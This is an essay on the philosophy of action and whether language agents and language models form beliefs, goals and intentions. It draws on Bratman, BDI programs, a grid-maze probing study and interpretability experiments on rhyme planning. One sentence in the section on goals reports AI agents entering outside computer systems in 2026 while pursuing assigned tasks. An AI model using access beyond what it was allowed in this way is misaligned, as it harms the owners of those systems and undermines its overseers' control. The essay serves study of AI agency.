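When Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) released the paper as a preprint, they reached the same tentative verdict, but had nothing to say about language agents. The version published in 2026 adds that coding agents can split a large task into parts, write and test code, and try something else when a plan fails. They find it natural to describe this in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. They then give three reasons for caution:

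- The user's prompt sets the agent's goals.
- Each session starts from a blank slate, so the agent doesn't build up lasting beliefs.
- Training, the developer's instructions and the user's instructions all pull on the agent's behaviour, and the result may be a patchwork of tendencies with no clear order among them.

They conclude that the question remains "genuinely open".

The point about memory seems the weakest of the three. Someone who can't form lasting memories can still make a cup of tea on purpose, and developers can give an agent notes to carry from one session to the next. The patchwork is a bigger problem. If the agent's behaviour comes from several competing tendencies, there may be no single pro-attitude that both caused its action and makes sense of it. Goldstein and Levinstein expect progress to be easier for theories that look for beliefs and desires in a system's internal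 states, since researchers can inspect every activation in a network, which they can't do with a brain.

### A model in a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of evidence. In the study, GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, had to find its way to a goal square on a grid. The grids measured from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and ranged from open rooms to mazes. The model received each grid as text and moved one step at a time.

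The model could see the whole grid, so the researchers could work out the best moves exactly. They had also tried hiding parts of the grid, but GPT-OSS-20B and even the stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking kept retracing their steps and heading for known dead ends. That made it hard to tell whether the models lacked ability or purpose.

When shown the whole grid, GPT-OSS-20B made more mistakes if the grid was larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. We would expect roughly this pattern from something that is trying to reach the goal but isn't very good at mazes.

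The researchers then looked for an internal representation of the grid in the model. They trained a probe to predict from the activations whether each cell contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. It classified about 70% of cells correctly. It tended to spread the agent and the goal over several neighbouring cells, and it was poor at finding walls. Its estimates of the agent's and goal's positions were on average less than two steps off, even on the largest grids. In a setting where this probe reached 76% accuracy, a simpler one reached only about 39%, so the information is not easy to read from the activations.

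With this map, the researchers could check whether the model's moves made sense given what it seemed to believe. A man who walks to a barber's shop, not knowing that it closed last week, still goes there on purpose. Similarly, a wrong turn can be sensible given an inaccurate map. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal according to the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded one. The figure was 88.4% on grids with few walls and 37.4% in full mazes. Arghal and colleagues conclude that inaccurate or fuzzy representations explain a substantial share of the failures, which therefore needn't show that the model lacked a goal.

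The numbers are suggestive, but there are reasons for caution. There are only four possible moves, and often more than one is optimal, so some mistakes would fit the decoded map by chance. The model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded one, at about 87% on average. If the model acted on exactly the decoded map, we would expect the opposite. The researchers think the probe loses information when they force it to pick a single cell each for the agent and the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the moves fitted the decoded map better than the real grid, though allowing more candidates also makes it easier for a move to count as correct.

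A second probe used the model's activations to predict its next move. It was right 66% of the time with activations recorded after the model had reasoned about the grid, and 42% with those recorded before. Accuracy for the map fell from 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model's representations away from the layout of the grid and towards the choice of the next step.

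For Davidson, though, the belief must also cause the action. To test this, the researchers replaced some of the model's activations with activations from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The model's choices changed only when they did this in all layers at once, and only at the tokens describing the grid or the token just before the move. Changing a single layer where they had read the map had no effect. The map may be a by-product that the probe can read but the model doesn't use, or the model may store the information in many places, so that changing one isn't enough. In the Othello experiment, by contrast, changing the decoded board did change the moves. The maze study found beliefs that would rationalise many of the model's moves, but it didn't establish whether those beliefs caused them.

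### The useless key

The study's most revealing evidence about goals came from grids containing a key. In one grid, the model had to fetch the key to open a locked door that blocked its way, and it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In another grid, two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model collected the key in 67% of runs and reached the goal in 71%, compared with 76% on the same grid without a key.

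Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and that the instruction in the prompt doesn't always suppress this association. If so, the goal in the prompt was only one of the influences on the model's behavior.

This doesn't show that the model wanted the key. Someone who means to go to the shops on a Saturday but drives towards the office is following a habit. He doesn't want to be at the office, and he'll probably turn round when he notices. We could look for a similar difference in a model by, for instance, making the route to the key much longer or reminding the model that there is no door. If either change stopped it from going for the key, its tendency to do so would look more like a habit than a goal.

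### Goals of one's own

Some people object that an agent must have goals of its own. In 2026, AI agents entered outside computer systems while pursuing tasks developers had assigned them. An article in Social Europe, an online magazine, argues that even these AIs weren't really agents. Its author defines agency as the capacity to originate one's own goals, and proposes testing whether a system can refuse a task on the basis of its own values or interests. The author argues that a system with its own goals would have questioned the assignment and probably done something else.

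People also get many of their goals from others. A courier who takes a parcel to an address someone else chose acts intentionally, and so does a child who tidies her room because her father told her to. Davidson's account doesn't restrict where a pro-attitude comes from, so if Larry wants a haircut only because his mother nagged him, he still goes to Gus's intentionally.

The article anticipates this reply and argues that the ability to refuse is what matters. It holds that a person who carries out an absurd or harmful order has to overcome something, such as her judgement or discomfort, whereas an AI system has no ends that could conflict with the order. Models do sometimes decline tasks, but the article attributes this to chance, because the same model may decline in one run and comply in another.

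This argument is better, but it assumes that nothing in the system can conflict with its instructions, which looks doubtful. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and GPT-OSS-20B drifted towards a key that its instructions gave it no reason to collect. Neither tendency amounts to having values, but each can conflict with a prompt. Inconsistent refusals are also weak evidence, since people resist pressure on some days and give in on others. A critic could answer that these tendencies aren't the system's own because they came from training. But many of our values came from our upbringing, and we would need a further reason to call those values ours while denying that the machine's tendencies are its own.

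List answers a related objection, that AI systems act only when someone prompts them. He compares such a system to a hibernating animal, whose agency is suspended for part of the year, and argues that the system can still be an agent while it is active. A drone that watches a coastline for months, dealing with threats nobody had specified in advance, would be taking some initiative even though someone else gave it the job. The booking agent does this on a small scale when it picks the 8:15 for a user who asked for a cheap morning train.

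The Social Europe article also raises the concern that calling these systems agents will let their makers escape responsibility. That is a good reason to be careful with the word, but it doesn't show whether a system acts intentionally. When a courier on a tight schedule knocks down a cyclist, we can hold the company responsible without denying that the courier was driving the van intentionally.

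## Intention as commitment to a plan, and programs built on it

Suppose the booking agent finds two suitable trains, the 8:15 and an 8:20, both at £32, and nothing it believes or wants favours either. It still has to pick one. If it picks the 8:15, it should then stop comparing and arrange everything else around that train. Davidson's account can explain why the agent buys a ticket, but it's harder to see how it explains why the agent settles on one train and sticks to it.

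The philosopher Michael Bratman thought that the purpose of intentions is to settle things in this way. *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) describes people as "planning creatures", who decide things in advance because they couldn't otherwise achieve anything complicated or coordinate with each other. Intentions are typically parts of such plans. He concluded that intending is a distinct state of mind, rather than a combination of believing and wanting.

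Plans are usually partial. A woman who decides on Monday to go to Leeds on Friday may not have chosen a train, but she now has to work out how to get there, which she wouldn't have to do if she merely wanted to go. Her decision also resists reconsideration. If she reconsidered it every few hours, neither she nor the friend meeting her could rely on it.

An intention also rules out decisions that conflict with it. Bratman can rationally want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing he can't do both, but it would be irrational for him to intend both. He calls a person's intentions *strongly consistent*, relative to her beliefs, if she could combine them into one plan and carry out all of it, given that her beliefs are true. Other things equal, rational intentions have to meet this standard, but desires don't.

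H. P. Grice analysed intention into simpler parts, proposing that to intend something is to will it and to believe that, as a result, one will do it. Since beliefs ought to be consistent, this would explain why intentions ought to be too. But Bratman can intend to stop at the bookshop on his way home while doubting that he will, because he tends to go into "automatic pilot" on his bike. Requiring only that he think it more likely than not doesn't help. If the booking agent has a 60% chance of getting a seat and, independently, a 60% chance of getting a taxi, it has only a 36% chance of getting both. It could then intend each but not both together, which would make it hard to plan a journey.

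### Two video games

Bratman uses an example to argue against what he calls the Simple View, that if someone does something intentionally, she intends to do it. According to *Contrastive Intentions*, this view initially strikes many people as obvious.

He is ambidextrous and plays two video games at once, one with each hand. In each game he has to guide a missile into a target. Both games are hard, so he doubts he'll hit either target. He also knows that the machines are linked and will shut down if he is about to hit both targets at once. Hitting either target earns a reward, so he decides that playing both games is worth the risk. He hits target 1 through skill, in just the way he was trying to.

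He seems to have hit target 1 intentionally. On the Simple View, he must then have intended to hit it. But his attitude to target 2 was the same, so he must have intended to hit that as well. He would then have had two intentions that he knew he couldn't fulfil together, which is irrational, yet it was reasonable for him to try to hit each target. Bratman concludes that he didn't intend to hit target 1, even though he hit it intentionally.

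A defender of the Simple View might say that Bratman intentionally hit one of the two targets but didn't intentionally hit target 1. Bratman replies that this is true of someone who shoots at two targets close together and isn't skilled enough to aim at either in particular. In the video games, however, his view of target 1 guides one of his hands throughout, and he stops when he sees that he has hit that target.

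He may have intended only to try to hit each target. Bratman suggests that a person does something intentionally if she wants to do it and therefore intends to try, does it in the course of carrying out that intention and in the way she was trying to, and succeeds in a way that depends appropriately on her skills. The word “appropriately” raises much the same difficulty as Davidson's “in the right way”.

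A booking agent could easily be in this position. Suppose two ticket sites often fail at the checkout, so the agent tries to buy the same seat on both, knowing that the bank will block the card if both charges arrive together. The purchase on the first site succeeds. If Bratman is right, the agent could have bought the ticket there intentionally without an intention to buy it there. A researcher who looked for that intention inside the system and didn't find it therefore couldn't conclude that the purchase was unintentional.

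### Choice with commitment

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, two computer scientists, put much of Bratman's theory into logic. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, offered their principles both as a specification for artificial agents and as an approximate theory of human action. They started from what they called a *persistent goal*:

P-GOAL(*p*) = GOAL(later *p*) and BEL(not *p*) and BEFORE(BEL(*p*) or BEL(never *p*), not GOAL(later *p*))

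An agent has *p* as a persistent goal if it has the goal that *p* will be true later, believes that *p* isn't true now, and won't give up the goal before it believes either that *p* has come true or that *p* never will. For example, *p* could be "the user has a ticket for the 8:15".

The first part of the definition is the choice. The agent chooses some of the futures it considers possible, and *p* comes true in all the chosen ones. The last part is the commitment. An agent intends an action when it has a persistent goal of doing that action just after believing that it is about to do it. The belief condition excludes some accidents, such as a cancellation that goes through only because the agent quoted the command in its notes.

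An agent like this would be too stubborn, because it would keep trying to buy the ticket after the user cancelled the trip. Cohen and Levesque therefore let a goal depend on a further condition, such as “the user wants to go to Leeds”. The agent may also drop the goal if it comes to believe this condition is false.

The definition is also meant to explain why we don't intend everything we expect to cause. In their example, someone intends to go to the dentist and believes that it will hurt. It hurts in every future she has chosen, so the pain counts as a goal in their thin sense. But it isn't a persistent goal, because she can drop it as soon as she learns that an anaesthetic might prevent the pain, even though she still thinks it might hurt.

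Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, argue that a dental patient who never stops believing that dentistry hurts still shouldn't have to intend the pain. They object that Cohen and Levesque's logic turns whatever an agent believes to be inevitable into one of its goals. In their own logic, the futures that represent a person's goals can include some she doesn't believe possible, such as one with a painless filling. This gives the right answer for an odd reason, since people can avoid intending pain without having a painless filling in mind.

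Bratman's explanation is more convincing. In his example, he intends to run a marathon and expects this to wear down his sneakers. If he intended to get to the track by nine, he would be disposed to work out how to get there. He isn't disposed to look for ways of wearing down his sneakers, so he doesn't intend to wear them down. The same test applies to a booking agent that takes the last cheap seat and leaves the next customer to pay more. The agent intends that result only if it is disposed to look for ways to bring it about, such as getting rid of a second cheap seat if one appeared.

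Bratman thinks the runner might nevertheless wear down the sneakers intentionally, for example if they were a family heirloom and he noticed the damage as he ran. Surveys give some support for separating doing something intentionally from intending to do it. *On trying to save the simple view* (2006) reports that people who read about morally significant cases are much more likely to judge that someone brought about an effect intentionally than that he intended it. This may partly reflect their wish to blame him, which also matters to how the law treats side effects. The video games raise no moral issue, so Bratman's argument doesn't depend on the surveys.

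### A program with intentions

Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff also built programs on these ideas, which people call belief-desire-intention or BDI programs. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, describe a loop that such a program runs again and again. Suppose a program of this kind is booking the train. It already intends to have a taxi bring the user to the station at 8:00. One cycle might go like this:

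1. *Update beliefs.* The rail site replies with three fares: £30 for a 7:50, £32 for the 8:15 and £38 for the 8:45. The program stores them as facts about the current state of the world.
2. *Generate options.* The reply triggers a stored plan for buying tickets. The plan applies only if the fare is under £40 and the card is valid, and all three trains qualify.
3. *Filter.* The 7:50 leaves before the taxi arrives, so the program discards it, although it is the cheapest. It picks the 8:15 from the other two and adds “buy the 8:15” to its intentions.
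4. *Act.* It carries out the next step of the plan and reserves a seat.
5. *Reconsider.* It reads any new messages, and drops the intentions it has fulfilled and those it can no longer fulfil. If someone else got the seat first, it drops the 8:15 and goes round again.

In the third step, the program's intention makes it treat the taxi as settled, which its beliefs and desires wouldn't do by themselves. A program that only weighed costs and benefits might have considered moving the taxi to save £2.

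### Bold and cautious agents

A settled plan can be a bad one. *Bold* agents finish a plan without reconsidering it, so one may buy a seat on the 8:15 just after the user has written to say that the meeting is cancelled. *Cautious* agents reconsider after every step, and one may still be comparing fares when the last seat sells out.

Rao and Georgeff give a practical argument for giving a program intentions as well as beliefs and desires. Under classical decision theory, an agent chooses afresh whenever something changes, whereas an ordinary computer program runs to the end regardless. They think neither approach works when the world changes about as fast as the program can think. A program that keeps a record of its chosen course of action can stick to it until something important happens, and only then reconsider.

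They applied it in OASIS, an air-traffic system on trial at Sydney airport when they wrote. One part of the system worked out a landing order and kept to that order until it believed that all the aircraft had landed or that the next one couldn't possibly arrive on time. It didn't recalculate the whole sequence when the wind changed if every aircraft could still land on schedule.

In their 1991 paper, Rao and Georgeff distinguish three kinds of commitment:

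| Commitment | When the agent drops its intention to buy the 8:15 |
|---|---|
| Blind | When it believes it has bought the ticket |
| Single-minded | When it believes it has bought the ticket, or that it no longer can |
| Open-minded | When it believes it has bought the ticket, or no longer has buying it as a goal |

If the train sells out, the blind agent keeps trying to buy a seat. If the user cancels the trip while there are still seats, only the open-minded agent gives up. Rao and Georgeff didn't think one kind was right for every purpose, and left the choice to whoever builds the system.

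### Is “intention” only a label?

A program runs the same way whether its programmers call a list in its memory “intentions” or “list 7”, so the name is no evidence that the program intends anything.

Rao and Georgeff say that a system described in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions needn't have a separate data structure for each. Their practical system stored an intention as a stack of plans, much as ordinary programs keep track of unfinished tasks. They called the part of the system that records its current course of action its "intentions", which could just be a convenient way to talk.

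The obvious reply is that the role matters. If an intention is whatever settles what an agent will do, rules out conflicting options, leads the agent to look for means and guides it until it finishes, then a list that does all this is an intention under any name. People's intentions presumably don't have labels in the brain either. A list called “intentions” that the program never consulted would not be an intention.

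I think the reply is right about the label, but a program has to do a lot to fill the role. Consider a script that keeps clicking "buy" until it has a ticket or the site shows that the train is full. If we say it has beliefs and goals, it seems to satisfy Cohen and Levesque's definition of a persistent goal. But the definition uses the symbols BEL and GOAL for beliefs and goals that a system is already assumed to have, so it can't show that the script has any. Searle would say its stored fares are about trains only because people read them that way.

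The landing program in OASIS came closer, since it kept its choice through some changes and dropped it after others. But people had done much of its planning by writing the stored plans, and the plans for individual aircraft included only the routes that used the least fuel. The program selected means from these plans and couldn't have invented one that was missing.

Bratman is irrational if he intends two things that he knows he can't do together, but if a fault in the filter let a program book a 7:50 train and an 8:00 taxi, we would more naturally say that it had a bug. One could argue that only something answerable to reasons can have intentions. But people also avoid most conflicts between their plans without thinking, and an agent that noticed the clash and moved the taxi would be doing roughly what we expect of a person.

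*Disjunctivism about Intending* argues against the dominant view that intending is a mental state like having a plan. On this account, acting with an intention to do something is, roughly, either doing it intentionally or failing in an attempt to do so, and the two cases share no single inner state. If this is correct, finding a plan-like state in a machine would not be finding its intention. The state could still help explain how the machine keeps to a course of action, which matters for deciding whether it acts intentionally.

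### Plan files

Many current language agents keep a plan in a text file. The booking agent's file might read "1. Buy the 8:15. 2. Book a taxi for 8:00. 3. Email the itinerary." The surrounding program adds this text to the network's input at each step. Unlike a BDI program, the network can write new plans, and usually no separate filter forces it to follow them.

In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that the mind can extend beyond the brain. Their example, retold in the online survey *Agents and Philosophy*, is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and looks things up in a notebook, much as other people use their memories. They argued that the notebook is part of Otto's memory. If they are right, a plan file outside the network might be part of an agent's intention, provided the agent uses it in the right way.

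The file easily meets the condition that plans are partial. “Buy the 8:15” doesn't specify which site to use or what to do if the card fails. It plausibly poses the problem of means too, since the agent will then look for a site and fill in the form. The other two conditions are harder to meet. The words may stay in the file for a week while the agent does something else. The agent may also add a 7:50 train to a plan with an 8:00 taxi, because nothing about a text file prevents contradictions.

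According to *Agents and Philosophy*, language models tend to revise their plans opportunistically instead of keeping stable commitments, and their plans often lack the structure that Bratman described. It cites no study for this claim. The claim is also ambiguous, because Bratman would want an agent to drop its plan to take a train if that train has sold out, but not because another train came first in the latest search results.

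A researcher could test for the difference using the two equally good trains. The researcher would let the agent write "8:15" in its file, then list the 8:20 first in the next search. If the agent stays with the 8:15 when it has the file but often switches when it doesn't, the file is keeping its choice stable.

That might only be copying, though, because a language model is more likely to generate “8:15” if “8:15” is already in its input. So the researcher should also change the file to “8:45” and see whether the agent moves the taxi and declines an earlier meeting in Leeds that it would otherwise have accepted. If the 8:45 then sells out, the researcher should check whether the agent looks for another way to get the user there. An agent that did all this would be using the file much as Bratman thinks people use their intentions.

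Even then, the commitment would belong to the network and the file together. The network can form plans in its activations while it generates text, but its weights keep no record of the booking.

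## Evidence of plans inside language models

A plan in a network's activations is much harder to find than one written in a file, because it is only a pattern in thousands of numbers, and the model may never output it as text. To show that a model has such a plan, researchers have to find an internal state that functions as an intention.

Iwan Williams, the philosopher who asked whether language models use maps of the world, looked for one in *Intention-like representations in language models?*, a preprint he explains in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *#26 Iwan Williams*. He lists five properties that philosophers, especially Bratman, associate with intentions:

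- *Directive function.* An intention has the job of changing the world to fit it, like the shopper's list in Anscombe's story.
- *Distality.* People can intend something for the next second, such as clicking their fingers, or for decades ahead, such as retiring.
- *Abstraction.* A dancer may intend very exact movements, but someone who intends to get a well-paid job leaves open which job it will be.
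- *Commitment.* An intention settles what a person will do, and she doesn't reopen the question without a good reason.
- *Planning.* An intention leads to further intentions about means, and limits what else a person can plan.

A state could have some of these properties and lack others. Williams thinks it is more informative to say which ones it has than to insist on a yes-or-no answer. He examines two kinds of state that researchers have found in language models, called function vectors and output features.

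### Function vectors

If we give a language model the words "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up", it will probably continue with "down". The prompt doesn't say to produce opposites, so the model has to infer the task from the examples. Eric Todd and colleagues looked for the internal state that represents the task. They found the attention heads (parts of a network that move information between tokens) that contributed most to the model's success. They then averaged each head's output over many example prompts and added the averages together to get a list of numbers called a *function vector*.

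The researchers could then use the vector without the examples. When they gave the model only the word “common” and added the vector for opposites to its activations, it produced “rare”. Other vectors made a model translate English words into Spanish or name the capitals of countries. A function vector resembles an intention in one important way, since it stands for a task and makes the model do it.

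### A rhyme chosen in advance

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming verse. They gave it the line “He saw a carrot and had to grab it,” and it continued “His hunger was like a starving rabbit”. They expected it to improvise, writing one word after another and looking for a rhyme only at the end of the line. But it might also have picked “rabbit” first and written the line to fit.

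To find out, they trained a second network, which is easier to interpret, to imitate parts of the first. Its activity breaks down into *features*, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word or a sound. An output feature makes the model more likely to produce a certain output. The researchers traced which features had contributed to “rabbit”, then tested their findings by changing Claude's own activations.

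1. *The word was there early.* Features for “rabbit” and “habit” were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of “grab it” had activated them.
2. *Suppressing it changed the ending.* When the researchers turned down the “rabbit” features, the model tended to end on “habit” instead, as in “His hunger was a powerful habit”.
3. *So did replacing it.* They turned down both “rabbit” and “habit” and turned up a feature for “green” that they had found in another poem. This made “green” a likely last word, although it doesn't rhyme with “grab it”. The change worked only at the line break, and had no effect at the other tokens.
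4. *The middle of the line depended on it too.* The “rabbit” features activated features for comparisons, which helped to produce the word “like”. Without “rabbit”, the model took a different route to its new ending.
5. *It worked in other poems.* The researchers inserted “rabbit” or “green” in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases.

After “The silver moon casts its gentle light,” for example, the model would normally write “Illuminating the peaceful night”. With “green” inserted, it wrote “Upon the meadow's verdant green”, which leads naturally to the new word. The result was less natural in a poem about a bot named Claude, where the model wrote “who tried to be helpful and green”.

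The 70% figure measures how often the model followed a plan that researchers had inserted, not how often it forms one itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that they chose to report successes. So the experiment is good evidence that this model sometimes picks a rhyme in advance, but it doesn't show how often.

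### Predicting a word and bringing it about

A state inside a network might predict a coming word without helping to produce it. Similarly, a falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle back up won't stop the storm.

This is why training a probe to read the coming word from a model's activations isn't enough to show that the model planned it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output many steps ahead, but counting in twos takes no planning. They use this example to criticize *Emergent Response Planning in LLM* (2025), which used probes to read attributes of a model's response before the response began, and treated their success as evidence of planning.

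To test whether a model's internal state helps produce a later word or only predicts it, researchers can change the state, as they did with Othello-GPT. The word should change only if the state helps produce it.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, ran both tests on the same models. They first trained probes to predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break of a couplet. In the largest Qwen, Gemma and Llama models they tested, the probes predicted the rhyme much better from the line break than from the words that followed. In ordinary prose, however, their probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than a guess based on word frequencies.

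Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with activations from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the lines now ended on the other rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost none did, even though the probes had found the rhyme there. Those two models relied on the last word of the first line throughout, and changing the activations at that word did change the rhyme. They suggest that the line break may only collect information from the rhyming word that the model doesn't use later.

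The result for Gemma comes from only five pairs of prompts, and the rate ranged from 40% to 90% across the pairs. The contrast with the other models is still large enough to show how misleading a successful probe can be.

*Intention Collapse* (2026) proposes measurements that have the same weakness. It uses "intention" for the internal state a model builds up before it answers, and "collapse" for the step from that state to words. The paper predicts that if a model spends longer thinking, its activations should have higher entropy and higher effective dimensionality, which roughly means they are more spread out and vary in more independent ways. Probes should also be able to recover facts and lines of reasoning that the final answer leaves out.

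These measure how much information is present before the output. A traveller still comparing six trains may have more information in mind than one who has picked the 8:15, but only the second intends to catch a particular train. A probe that recovers the five trains she rejected has found something she considered. To measure intention, researchers would also have to show which outcome the model's internal state favours and whether changing that state changes what the model does.

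### Do other models write towards a rhyme?

A model that ends a line of poetry with the right rhyme may not have planned the words before it. Hanna and Ameisen therefore require a plan to involve both forward and backward planning. In *forward planning*, an internal state causes the model to output a particular word or concept later. In *backward planning*, the same state also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for that word or concept. Suppose a model has read "The capital of Texas" and already has an active state for "Austin". That state may cause the model to write "Austin" two words later, but the model would have written "is" first anyway, so this is only forward planning.

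Researchers tested Qwen-3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. One task was to continue “Someone who handles financial records is”. The answer is “an accountant”, so a model has to anticipate the noun to choose “an” over “a”. Only the largest model did this reliably, while the smallest ones always wrote “a”. On a similar task, models sometimes worked out that one dog was left but still wrote “there are 1 dog”.

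In the largest model, features for “accountant” were active before it wrote “an”, and switching them off made “an” less likely. When a model had wrongly preferred “a”, making those features five times as strong often corrected the error. The effect became much weaker when the researchers held the model's other features fixed, so it must have depended partly on other features, such as those for choosing an article, and not only on a simple association between the two words. This looks like a real plan, though it involves preparing only one word.

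The couplets gave weaker evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen turned down the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and turned up those for another. The larger models then ended on the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal success rate of about 60% for the largest. The words in the middle of the second line changed too, but they didn't make the new rhyme any easier to reach than the original words had. The models seemed to start the second line with little planning, then retrieve the first line's sound near the end and choose a word to match. Anthropic's researchers had expected to find this kind of improvisation in Claude.

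Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights and reached a more positive conclusion, that planning of this kind is universal. They took the average difference between a model's activations for lines with one rhyme and lines with another, and added it at a single token. After “Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing”, one model wrote “Soaring above where true joy will sing”. When they pushed it towards words like “night”, it wrote “Soaring above bathed in a golden light”.

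They also tested whether the middle of a line prepared for its ending. They deleted the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the same model to fill in the missing word. Without the first line, the model had no indication that the word should rhyme. Yet every model chose a word with the right rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the second line must have made such a word more likely.

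The two studies disagree partly because they set different standards. Maar and colleagues test whether a line favours its rhyme more than expected by chance, while Hanna and Ameisen test whether the altered line favours the new rhyme more than the original line did. A model that prepares only slightly for the rhyme could pass the first test and fail the second.

The location of the intervention also weakens the evidence. Most of the 23 models responded clearly only when the researchers changed activations at the last word of the first line, which may simply have made the models treat “wing” as if it were “night”. An improvising poet who was misled about the line she had to rhyme with would also end on the wrong rhyme, without having planned anything. The evidence is better for Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, which also responded to changes at the line break. Even in Gemma 2 9B, the two attention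 heads that carried most of the effect in the examples studied usually mattered only towards the end of the line.

Both studies found that larger models plan more. Hanna and Ameisen also suggest that the first stage of training does little to encourage planning, because the network always receives the correct previous words, even when it would have written something else. When developers train a model on its own output, it has to continue from a badly chosen "a". These experiments don't test the effect of such training, but if Hanna and Ameisen are right, the booking agent might plan further ahead than the results suggest, since its developers may have rewarded it for completing whole tasks.

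### How close these states come to intentions

According to the abstract on PhilPeople, a website where philosophers list their work, Williams's overall result is “mixed”. His assessment comes out roughly like this:

| Property | Function vectors | Output features |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function | Partly | Partly |
| Distality | Yes, over short distances | Yes, over short distances |
| Abstraction | Yes | Yes |
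| Commitment | Weak | Weak |
| Planning | Not yet studied | Fairly strong |

Both kinds of state seem to have a directive function because they cause the model to do something. But if a state gets its function from its history, as the frog's did, some of its effects may not be part of that function. As Williams points out, a state that developed during the first stage of training may have been useful only for predicting existing text. A "rabbit" feature might then have the function of predicting other people's poems, and only incidentally affect the model's own. Training that rewards a model for what it writes could give the feature the function of producing "rabbit". Two models could therefore have much the same feature, but with a directive function in only one of them.

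The same state may also do different things at different times. A function vector or output feature that is active while the network is still processing a long prompt isn't yet producing text, and may only represent what is in the prompt. In Anthropic's study, the "green" feature was active on the word "green" in many kinds of contexts, but it acted as a plan only at the line break of a poem.

Ward (2026) suggests another way to decide whether a state that directs behaviour is a representation, by asking whether it helps to explain how a system reaches a particular outcome even when conditions vary. The 25 poems give this some support, since the inserted "rabbit" features led the model to much the same ending from many different first lines.

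There is some evidence for distality, but it is limited. Friedman and Duede (2026) report in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that both kinds of state can concern outputs at least ten tokens away. That is enough for a line of verse, but a person's intention to catch a train tomorrow has to last much longer.

How abstract these states are depends on what researchers vary. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opielka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) compared function vectors for the same concept taken from open-ended and multiple-choice questions. The vectors were nearly orthogonal, meaning they pointed in almost unrelated directions. Other vectors represented the concept more consistently, but they came from different parts of the network than those that drove its behaviour. So the state that makes a model produce an opposite may be closer to “give the opposite in this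 kind of exercise” than to a general “give the opposite”.

Changing the language had less effect. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and replaced its features for opposites with features for synonyms. Both sets of features came from English prompts, yet the model now gave a synonym in all three languages, though the researchers had to make the synonym features six times as strong as usual.

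According to Williams, the model's plans differ most clearly from human intentions in commitment. An intention is supposed to rule out its rivals, but at the line break "rabbit" and "habit" were both active and both influenced what came next. Because the model chooses each token partly at random, it might write "rabbit" seven times out of ten and "habit" some of the other times, so its internal state makes one ending more likely but doesn't determine which one it writes.

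Perhaps the words already written help commit the model to an ending, much as a plan file keeps the booking agent on course. Once the model has written “His hunger was like a starving”, “habit” would be a very odd ending. But this is a weaker kind of commitment than Bratman described, because the decision would become firm only as the model wrote more of the line.

The case for planning is stronger, at least for output features. A feature for a rhyming sound activated features for words with that sound, which is something like choosing a means to an end. The features for one of those words, “rabbit”, then influenced the words leading up to it. The research on function vectors didn't test for such relations.

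*Artificial Artists and their Intentions*, by Williams and five co-authors, goes further than Williams's own paper. It argues that at least some generative models may have all three kinds of intention that philosophers have thought an artist needs. The verse experiment seems to me to support the more cautious verdict of Williams's own paper. It found a state that picks out a future word and helps to bring it about, but that state never ruled out a rival state.

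### Can we find an intention without watching behaviour?

Williams lists what intentions do and checks whether a state inside the model does the same things. Other philosophers do this for beliefs and desires. Friedman and Duede think this whole approach is too fragile, because quite different mental states can fit the same list.

Believing something is different from merely accepting it. A barrister may accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent, and everything she does in court will fit that assumption. To find out whether she believes it, we would have to see what she does elsewhere, when the stakes are different. If a probe finds a state for “the client is innocent”, we can't tell from that alone whether the state is belief or acceptance.

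They make a similar point about commitment. People often keep a plan B in mind, and it affects how they carry out plan A. For example, a traveller who intends to catch the 8:15 may buy a flexible ticket in case she has to take the 8:45, but she is still committed to the 8:15. Friedman and Duede suggest that "habit" might be Claude's plan B in the same sense. If so, its influence on the line doesn't show that the model lacked a commitment to "rabbit".

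I find this only partly convincing. The traveller's plan B keeps an option open, but it doesn't make her any more likely to board the 8:45 while the 8:15 is running normally. The "habit" features, by contrast, make the model more likely to write "habit" even when nothing has gone wrong with "rabbit". Still, the example shows that having two active alternatives doesn't rule out a commitment. We would need to know how the model treats each of them when circumstances change.

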